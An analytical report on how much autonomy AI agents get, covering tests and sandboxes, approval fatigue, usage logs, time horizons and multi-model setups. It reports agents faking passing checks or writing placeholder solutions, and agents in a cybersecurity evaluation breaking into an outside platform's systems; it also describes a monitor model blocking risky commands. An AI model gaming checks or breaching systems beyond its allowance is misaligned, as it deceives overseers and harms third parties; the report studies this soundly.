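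The agent needs both a test suite and a sandbox because they guard against different failures. Tests can confirm that a program works without revealing that the agent deleted somebody's data to make room for it. A sandbox protects the data but doesn't check whether the program works. Tests can also be incomplete, and some agents cheat. Rahman and colleagues found runs in which the agent faked a passing check or wrote a placeholder instead of a real solution, most often on open-ended tasks with no automatic check to catch this.

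Automatic verification is a large part of the reason coding agents can run longer than most others. An agent can run a compiler or test suite as often as it needs, get results within minutes, and use them to fix errors before they spread. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a software engineer's guide to working with agents, argues that autonomy should depend on the available verification and on how easily people can undo the work. By this standard, an agent that rewrites payment software with strong tests and an easy way to restore the old version can have more freedom than one that writes documentation nobody can check against a reliable source. Errors in the payment software are easier to find and reverse, even though the work sounds riskier.

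For work without tests, developers can train a model to do some of the checking. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on their labelled runs and used it to choose among several attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on terminal tasks, but only from 50.1% to 53.2% on bioinformatics tasks, which were not in Scout's training data. Such a checker helps less than a good test suite would, and it can choose a correct attempt only if the agent has produced one.

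### Why research systems need fewer limits

When a run fails in a research project, researchers usually lose only computing time. They can reset the environment and try again, and they often want the failures. Zhao needed hundreds of them to show how errors depend on length. A step cap would cut off the long runs that such studies are meant to measure, and a person who corrected the agent halfway would make its score meaningless. One success in several attempts can be enough for a demonstration because no customer acts on the result, whereas a nurse needs the recommendation for the current patient to be right.

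This holds only while the experiment stays isolated. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR reported the following month.

### When approvals become routine

A common objection to human approval is that people stop paying attention. The evidence is strongest for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early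 in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake could not harm their own projects, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Still, a catch rate near this low would make review almost useless. If the reviewer of the 40-step task caught 13.6% of faulty blocks, success would rise only from 67% to 70%, and the task would still need at least four interruptions.

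Frequent approval requests can also lead people to remove protections. Almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Osmani calls it "permission laundering" when people tire of approving requests and give the agent far more access than it needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that people who keep approving requests can't leave the agent alone with a large task.

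Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in longer runs, has a second model review each of Claude Code's actions and block the risky ones. The second model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers caught only six that it missed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

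The objection applies less to approvals that are rare and require a real decision. When Claude Code presented plans instead of single commands, users rejected 39% of them. The experts in Pan and colleagues' cases mostly review a finished recommendation or report, which is more like a plan than a stream of commands. Nobody has run the equivalent test on these experts, for example by putting a wrong recommendation in a nurse's queue after 50 correct ones.

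## How much autonomy agents are given in use and in tests

Usage logs record how long agents work before a person steps in, so they don't depend on builders' memory or estimates. The most detailed public logs come from coding agents. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the median turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The median had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months.

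The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suspects that the mix of users and projects changed, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. Such a change can lower the percentile even if no individual user becomes more cautious.

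Later logs also contain mostly short turns and a few very long ones. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code data from companies that track their software teams with Jellyfish's analytics. In spring 2026 the median was one minute, the shortest duration the researchers' formula can produce, so it is compatible with Anthropic's 45 seconds. One turn in 100 lasted more than 27 minutes, and one in 1,000 more than 94. These durations include idle gaps, so the 94 minutes are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 45 minutes.

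Some of the longest turns contained little work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Neither agent needed much freedom to make decisions.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The 99.9th percentile in this data was almost an hour. These volunteers are early adopters and may give agents more freedom than most people do. About 69% of the data come from Claude Code, so the study is mainly an outside check on that product.

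### Who steers a coding session

An agent's autonomy also depends on who makes the decisions, which running time doesn't show. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

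Each prompt set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes over 100. *SWE-chat* contains 2 million tool calls and 229,000 prompts, or about nine calls per prompt, which is close to Anthropic's figure. The average hides large differences between sessions:

| Sessions | Claude's actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| Users rated as novices at the task | 5 |
| User makes over 80% of execution decisions | 8 |
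| All sessions | 10 |
| Users rated as experts at the task | 12 |
| Claude makes over 80% of planning decisions | 16 |

When Anthropic compared similar kinds of work, agents still took more actions per prompt for experts than for novices. But a model judged users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precise their instructions were. A detailed request could therefore both raise a user's expertise rating and give the agent more to do.

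An average of ten actions suggests that many coding runs exceed ten steps, the maximum for about two thirds of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey. Interactive coding suits long runs because the user is usually nearby and can test the result.

People also supervise differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each action in advance, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

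The increase in interruptions may also have other causes. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Users make most corrections after the agent has stopped. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns but pushed back on the result in 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. Only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the developers' saved changes. Some of the rest was probably exploratory, but a long uninterrupted run still doesn't mean the user accepted the work.

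Agents also limit their own autonomy by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In a sample of the times it stopped to ask, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. But Baumann and colleagues report that agents rarely stop to ask.

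### Agents that run unattended

Anthropic's figures for turn length, approvals and decisions all describe interactive sessions. The June study excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls "a substantial share of activity". For example, it leaves out runs in which a company's software starts Claude Code every night to update old components with nobody watching. The most autonomous uses are therefore the most likely to be missing. Jellyfish Research may have captured some of them but did not report them separately.

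Anthropic's data from its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, cover a wider range of agents. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which included writing a compiler and searching for unknown security flaws.

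Claude made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved. Anthropic therefore treats the shares as upper bounds, so at least a quarter of the calls would have run without a person. But Anthropic can't see what happens after a call. For example, an agent may draft a contract with nobody watching and then send it to a lawyer for review. Some of the riskiest calls may also have been tests.

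The sample counts tool calls instead of agents, so an agent that makes 1,000 calls weighs as much as 1,000 agents that make one each. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions, so it can't tell from this data how long any of these agents ran.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers cloud agents that work on remote machines while the developer does something else. In June 2026, about a third of single-turn conversations led to a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), and 67% of those requests were merged into the project. More than four in five conversations with 12 or more turns led to a pull request, and 59% of those were merged. About 22% of single-turn conversations therefore produced an accepted change, compared with at least 47% of the longer ones.

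Some single-turn conversations were probably just questions, which would never lead to a pull request. But developers who wanted finished code often had to give further instructions, even when the agent could work alone between them.

Jellyfish reports that agents now open nearly half of the pull requests at the companies that use AI most. This figure is a poor measure of supervision because it counts any pull request that an agent opened or added code to, even if a developer approved every command.

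OpenAI's figures add up the working time of multiple agents. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users at the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires an average of more than 2.5 agents running at once. *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the total for OpenAI's research staff at 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August. Both figures could come from a few agents that run all day or from many that stop every few minutes.

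### What agents can do in tests

Agents can complete much longer tasks in tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's latest tests, the best public models succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people 27 hours. This task length, called the time horizon, is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR added harder tasks for this update because its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

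A 50% success rate is too low for most deployments. If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, as METR found in 2025, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly four and a half to seven hours. Nobody knows the 99% horizon, and METR (2026) estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98% and every 99% horizon would be zero.

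An agent's chance of success can also vary between tasks of similar length, so the 50% rate doesn't apply to each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

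A company could therefore let an agent work alone on a task near its horizon if it knew that the task was in the reliable third, but it would need many trials to find out. METR runs each task six times, and an agent that succeeds 61% of the time would still succeed in all six runs about one time in twenty.

METR's tasks are also easier to delegate than most office work because they are self-contained, have clear instructions and come with a way to score the result. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the task, more like freelancers than employees who know the project. An employee might finish a "27-hour" task sooner, and an agent might do worse than its time horizon suggests if only a colleague knew much of the necessary information.

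Models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why a 27-hour task is not a 27-hour run

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent runs. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent that worked five times as fast as a person would take 5.4 hours to finish a task that takes a person 27 hours.

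The same task can also take different agents very different amounts of time. *AgentTime* (2026), which studied whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, included a preliminary experiment in which two agents had to rebuild existing programs, a task that could take a person hours or days. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and passed 65.1% of the tests, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5%. If autonomy is measured by running time, Claude was almost five times as autonomous as GPT-5.5, although they had the same task and similar results.

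An agent can run for a long time without completing a difficult task. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes 30-hour open-ended runs on a virtual island with 13 Claude Code agents, five Codex agents and five Kimi Code agents. All the agents kept notes in memory files, which grew steadily.

The Codex and Kimi agents tried far fewer activities than the Claude agents. Only one Codex agent reported building a tower, and only one of the ten Codex and Kimi agents reported reaching a landmark called the Spire. The Codex agents also spent more of their time in their workspace and resting than the Claude agents. These runs show that agents can keep going for more than a day, but the researchers chose the duration, and the agents did not complete 30 hours of skilled work.

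### Unused capability or insufficient reliability?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than people give them. In February it compared Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours with the length of Claude Code turns, only one in a thousand of which lasted more than 42 minutes. It also noted that the two numbers measure different things. The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the model runs. A model working five times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in an hour, which is not much longer than 42 minutes.

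The median turn of 45 seconds is still far below what models can do, but many requests are small. In *SWE-chat*, the most common specific request was to explain existing code, at 18.2% of prompts. A short turn spent answering a simple question doesn't show whether the user would trust the agent with a longer task.

Anthropic's other evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly between model releases. If model ability had been the only thing holding users back, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Jellyfish Research did see the 99.9th percentile jump above 150 minutes when Claude Opus 4.7 came out, and concluded that new models extend long runs. But the figure soon settled near 90 minutes, within the previous model's range of 70 to 100 minutes. This small lasting change fits Anthropic's account better.

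A more direct way to separate the explanations is to compare use of the same agent in different settings, as Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) did for Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. Of the people with personal accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex. The share was 17.3% among users with business accounts, and almost all active OpenAI staff used it every week. They argue that such differences would not arise if adoption depended only on what the model can do, and that access to files, training and a way to review the work also matter.

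This shows that the setting matters, but not that outsiders are too cautious. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and often do work close to the systems they develop. People who adopt an agent also don't necessarily give it much autonomy. According to OpenAI, 25.6% of individual Codex users had made at least one request by May 2026 that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated these times from a sample of 0.1% of users, and a long request doesn't show that the agent completed it alone.

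The rival explanation for the short runs in Pan and colleagues' survey is that agents still fail too often. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, tested models on 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop, with no limit on tool calls. The best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the tasks. The researchers concluded that the short runs in the survey reflect "genuine capability limitations".

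Some failures involved simple inferences. GPT-5 read a message from a customer who wanted a refund after a package had arrived, but didn't recognize the request as a return. Limiting the number of steps the agent could take would not have prevented this mistake, since it had already retrieved the right information.

These tests suggest that builders had good reason to limit agents at the time of Pan and colleagues' survey. But the tests date from late 2025, and models have improved a lot since then, so newer evidence is needed to judge whether those limits are still justified.

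The most useful newer evidence comes from OpenAI's own researchers, who have little reason to restrict agents. Yet OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

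*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. The extrapolated horizon for September is 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam matched the models, the benchmark estimate was still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

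An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of several hours if reliability falls slowly with task length. Critics of Naam's comparison have pointed out that some short requests fail because they are vague or impossible, or because the agent lacks access to something. Such failures limit how far people can rely on an agent in practice, but they don't all show a lack of skill.

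Users also intervene for different reasons. When Claude analysed 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, users had most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they had already received enough help to continue alone. An interruption may involve neither excessive caution nor the correction of a mistake, for example when a developer tells the agent that a customer has changed the requirements.

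Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Differences between settings suggest that many people could delegate more than they do. But OpenAI's results show that on tasks of several hours, agents often still need help even when their users are willing to delegate. To separate the two explanations more clearly, researchers could have the same agent attempt the same real tasks with and without a person who may step in, and have reviewers compare the results. If the agent did just as well alone, the supervision would have been unnecessary.

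### Companies became more cautious in 2026

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026), in the technology publication VentureBeat, reports a survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents who allowed some changes to live systems on the basis of automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The August figure consisted of 32% who already allowed such changes for specific low-risk cases and 24% who were building towards it. If people simply needed time to get used to capable agents, trust should have risen as they gained experience.

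The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, while use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies can evidently adopt automated checks and still keep a human reviewer.

The two surveys had different respondents, all of them VentureBeat readers or panel members who chose to take part. About 118 of August's 140 respondents were from organizations with autonomous agents. Even if those 118 were a random sample, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August, but this doesn't explain the fall, which was just as clear within that group (from 88% to 61%). Still, two surveys a month apart can't establish a trend across companies in general.

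Plumb notes that the data don't show why respondents became more cautious. Many had practical reasons to keep a reviewer. Among respondents whose organizations test agents and other AI features before release, 61% reported that, within the previous year, at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers.

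## How many models an agent combines

The builders of 22 deployed agents told Pan and colleagues how many models their agents use, and 59% of these agents combine more than one. Half of the 20 interviewed teams also combine models. Developers add models to save money on easy tasks, to handle material such as speech or chemistry, to check another model's output, or to pool several answers to the same question.

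### Sending easy work to a cheaper model

One interviewed team, whose agent helps engineers investigate incidents, sends simple subtasks to small models and complex reasoning to a powerful one. Developers call this routing, and they can either fix the route for each subtask in advance or have a program predict from the request which model it needs. In a cascade, a cheaper model answers every request first, and the system passes the request to a more expensive one only if the first answer doesn't look reliable enough.

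Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per case and the strong one costs 10. If the cheap model settles 70% of cases, the mean cost is

$$1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 4$$

instead of 10. A router that recognized every easy case in advance would cost slightly less, $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 10 = 3.7$. The cascade avoids this prediction but needs a way to tell whether an answer is good enough. It stays cheaper than the strong model alone as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of cases.

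An escalated case goes through both models, so its user waits for both. If the cheap model takes 10 seconds, the strong one takes 60, and the hardest 30% of cases are escalated, the mean wait falls from 60 seconds to 28. Users with those hardest cases wait 70 seconds, 10 more than they would without the cascade.

A cascade also lets through errors that the cheap model makes confidently. If 5% of the answers it settles are wrong, then 3.5% of all cases end in an error that the strong model never checks, though it might have made the same error. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two cheap models built for grading with general language models. The language models repeated nearly all of one cheap model's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort, and cascades brought only small gains. Grading is a narrow task, so a strong model may correct more of the cheap model's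 errors on other tasks.

The savings matter only if the model is a large part of the cost. Pan and colleagues' interviewees said the cost of running their agents was negligible compared with that of experts such as doctors and senior engineers. Suppose a run costs $1 and saves a nurse 50 minutes, worth $50. A cascade that cuts the cost to 40 cents saves 60 cents, or about 1% of the benefit, which is hardly enough to justify maintaining a second model. But a consumer service that saved 60 cents on each of a million daily requests would save $600,000 a day.

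Routing can also improve results when different models are good at different things. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested which model gave the most varied set of answers to open-ended questions. On one set of questions, more than five models were each clearly the best for at least 5% of the questions. A router that can predict the best model for each question could therefore do better than any one of these models.

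### Speech, chemistry and other special skills

Some agents combine models because one model can't do the whole job. The two voice agents among the interview cases combine a language model with a text-to-speech model, and three other teams pair models built for chemistry with a general reasoning model. Four of the five teams that fine-tune models on examples from their own field use them together with off-the-shelf ones.

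General models can make some of these specialized models unnecessary. Among the freight agents that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, the one built on GPT-Live uses a single model for the work that the other two do with three. The count also depends on which kinds of model are included, since each of the three agents contains only one language model.

### A second model as reviewer

GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can pass its plans, code or tests to a reviewer called Rubber Duck, which runs on a model from a different developer. GitHub argues that a model has the same blind spots when it reviews its work as when it produced it. Copilot runs the reviewer at only a few points. One is after it drafts a plan, because an early mistake can affect everything built on it.

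GitHub tested pairing a coding model with a reviewer model on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 74.7% of the modest gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On problems that span at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. In one case, the reviewer flagged a proposed job scheduler that would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

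GitHub did not report how Sonnet performed with another Claude model as the reviewer, so the test can't separate the benefit of a different model from the benefit of a second check. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that one model can provide some of the variety that comes from using different models. In its tests, a model checked proofs with 12 prompts, each aimed at a different aspect of correctness. This worked better than running the best single prompt 12 times. Merging all 12 into one long prompt did about as well as a basic prompt, so keeping the checks separate was important.

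Some products available to ordinary users have one developer's model review the work of another's. In May, GitHub (2026) added a Claude reviewer for sessions that run on GPT, and GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes the reviewer as built into the product. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, GPT drafts research reports and Claude checks their structure, completeness and citations. This is the default for customers who have enabled Anthropic's models.

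### Pooling answers from different models

Pooling can mean a vote, an average or a further model that merges several answers into one. For averaged forecasts, there is an exact formula for how much pooling helps. If $p_b$ is the probability that model $b$ gives an event, $\bar{p}$ is the average over $B$ models, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

$$(\bar{p} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b - y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b - \bar{p})^2$$

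The pool's squared error is the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.5, and the event happens. The models' squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The variance is 0.04, so the pool's squared error is 0.09, lower than the average but much higher than the better model's 0.01.

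Over many questions, averaging two models' forecasts can give a lower error than either model alone. Suppose one model gives an event a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5, their forecasts are reversed for the next event, and both events happen. Each model has an average squared error of 0.13, while the averaged forecast has an error of 0.09. Mixing helps when the models are about equally good and do badly on different questions. Comparing a mixture only with the average error of its members is a weak test, because a mixture of forecasts can never do worse than that.

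The best-known pooling method is Mixture-of-Agents, in which several models answer a question and another model merges their answers, sometimes over several rounds, called layers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), a system of six open models and three layers scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 judge to compare answers to everyday requests with reference answers.

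In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain came from using different models. They replaced the six models' answers with six answers from the best model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, and kept the same merging model. With two layers, the single-model version scored 65.7% and the mixture 59.1%. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, and the weakest of the six models scored 25.4%. Both versions beat WizardLM alone, but the weak models lowered the mixture's score.

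The same study also tested three small models, each with its own specialty, in 13 mixtures. One general model, Qwen2-7B, merged the answers in all the pooled results below.

| Test | Best model alone | Best of the 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

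On the MATH test, the mathematics model did better alone than either kind of pool, probably because the general model that merged the answers was worse at mathematics. The comparison also depends on knowing which model is best for each question. When Li and colleagues combined the three tests into one, two of the mixtures beat the single-model pool, but by less than half a percentage point.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, reached a more favourable conclusion about mixing models. In their voting experiments, 16 identical agents answered 65.3% of questions correctly, while two agents with different models and different personas answered 67.7%. With different models but no personas, it took four agents to beat the 16. However, the figure for identical agents is an average over three small models, so the result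 doesn't show whether mixing models beats using the best of the three.

### Newer models and shared errors

Both studies used models that are now old or small. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on 113 forecasting questions. Always answering 50% would score 0, and perfect foresight would score 100. The study averaged three forecasts from each model, so it compared mixing models with using a single model repeatedly. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a model trained specifically for forecasting raised the gain to about 2.7 points.

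The most useful member of a pool may not be the most accurate. When Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team of five forecasts, leaving out Grok 4 worsened the score by 1.7 points, more than leaving out any other model. Grok was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others. The researchers also report that the best team never drew all five forecasts from one model, but their search ruled this out by allowing at most three from each.

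Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested merging answers on 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark of factual questions. The merging model answered 46.5% correctly on its own. Its accuracy fell to 41.5% when it was given answers from three weaker models and rose to 62.0% with answers from three stronger ones. Much of that improvement came from seeing any strong answer. The model averaged 55.3% when given just one of the three strong answers and 58.7% when given three copies of one. Kim did not test three separately generated answers from the best of the strong models, which would be the fairest comparison with the mixture.

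Combining good models helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

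Panels of models that grade other models' work have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best judge outperformed the whole panel of nine. A standard statistical formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of every two judges have correlation $\rho$, then averaging $n$ judges is worth as much as averaging

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar limit for pools of language models, beyond which adding models no longer removes the remaining uncertainty.

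*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models from the same developer. Combining models that make different errors may therefore require including a less accurate one, as with Grok 4 in the forecasting team.

All of these experiments pool answers to separate questions, whereas an agent takes many steps that depend on one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 13 mixtures of models in teams of web research agents. When a lead agent directed the others, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only a strong model. When the agents debated as equals, mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model in the mix.

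Mixing strong and weak models under a lead agent lowered the score in two of the three model families. The one exception was a weaker Claude model directing stronger ones, which scored 42%, compared with 32% when all the agents used the stronger model.

For most agents, this evidence favours starting with several attempts by the best available model. Adding another model is worth trying if it is nearly as good and makes different mistakes when tested on the team's own cases. Forecasting is unusually well suited to combining models because their probabilities can be averaged. An agent repairing a program usually has to choose between competing repairs because it can't average them.

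### What each extra model costs to maintain

Each model in a deployed agent needs its own prompts, tests and contract, and has its own retirement date. Pan and colleagues found that teams' prompts and tests become tied to the behaviour of a particular model. The contract matters because many agents handle confidential data. The insurance-approval team, for instance, relies on an agreement that stops its model provider from training on medical records, and would need another agreement to add a model from a different provider.

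A team that builds an agent does not control when a provider retires a model the agent uses. Anthropic deprecated Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, so Kim and colleagues could test nine models on four of their benchmarks but only eight on the other two. A deployed agent that depended on that model would need a replacement before the provider switched the old one off.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of models. If each model has two versions in use, an agent with $m$ models has $2^m$ combinations, or 4 for two models and 16 for four. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each of 100 test cases for each combination, testing 4 combinations takes about 33 hours and testing 16 takes about 133. Such manual checking is common, as 74% of the deployed agents in the survey rely on people to evaluate their output.

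Teams can avoid testing every combination by upgrading one model at a time, so that four upgrades need four rounds of testing instead of 16. In a fixed workflow, they can also test each subtask separately, but parts that pass separately can still fail together. For example, if a new version of the model that summarizes a doctor's notes leaves out dates, the unchanged model that checks how long a patient has had physiotherapy will fail.

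A research project can mostly ignore this maintenance work. Li and colleagues could compare 13 mixtures because each one had to work only once, with fixed versions of open models. A company that deployed one of those mixtures would have to keep all its models working together for as long as customers used the agent.

### When an upgrade breaks the agent

Difficult upgrades can also increase the number of models an agent uses. One interviewed team, whose agent recommends repairs for engineers to carry out, keeps older models running alongside new ones because upgrades can break its workflows. A newer model may do better on benchmarks but still fail in an existing agent, for example by adding a polite explanation to an answer when the next program requires a single word.

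A team that keeps an old model alongside a new one maintains more models, but does not always combine more of them on a task. If each model serves a different workflow, each task still uses only one. The survey question covered models used together on a single task, so a respondent who counted every model the team runs would have given too high a figure. Keeping an old model is also a temporary solution, because its provider will eventually retire it.

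Some companies try to make models interchangeable from the start. In an interview in Computer Weekly's *DBS holds off on letting AI agents run on their own*, Nimish Panchmatia, chief data and transformation officer of the Singaporean bank DBS, says the bank designed its systems to work with any language model. He expects these models to become a utility. This design makes it easier to connect a new model, but the team must still check that its prompts work as well with it.

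### Open and closed models

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, which customers can reach only through a provider's service. The other three used open-weight models, which a company can download and run on its own hardware. They did so to cut the cost of heavy use or because regulations prevented them from sharing sensitive data. One of the three had fine-tuned an open model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on graphics processors the company already owned.

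Even if the 20 teams were a random sample, 17 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share of about 62% to 97%. The interviews took place in 2025, and the balance can shift as open models improve. The reviewers that GitHub and Microsoft offered in 2026 still pair closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but two products are too few to show what companies in general do.

Open models are most likely to spread where agents handle many requests or confidential data. A hospital that uses an agent a few hundred times a day gains little from cheaper tokens, while a company that processes millions of requests may save enough to pay for its own hardware. Teams can also combine open and closed models, for instance by using an open model for confidential records and a closed one for everything else, which would increase the number of models per agent.

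A company that has downloaded an open model's weights can keep using the same version for as long as it has suitable hardware, with no retirement date. It still has to maintain the model.

### Many agents, one model

DBS uses a chain of roughly 70 to 80 agents to prepare credit memos, which it uses to make lending decisions for large companies. Computer Weekly reports that the agents draw on annual and sustainability reports, the client's financial data, news and internal notes. The bank has not said how many language models the agents run on, and it could be just one.

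Even the number of agents is uncertain. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers* reports that the agents perform more than 70 tasks, so the higher agent counts may partly reflect tasks rather than agents. DBS also says it has more than 2,000 models, but these serve 430 uses across all its data analytics and AI.

Failures are harder to trace in a long chain, so DBS limits the number of steps and checks the work between stages. Bankers then question the system about its conclusions and ask for evidence. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) describes similar human review at other companies, such as Duke Energy, where engineers check the results of agents that run simulations for planning the electrical grid.

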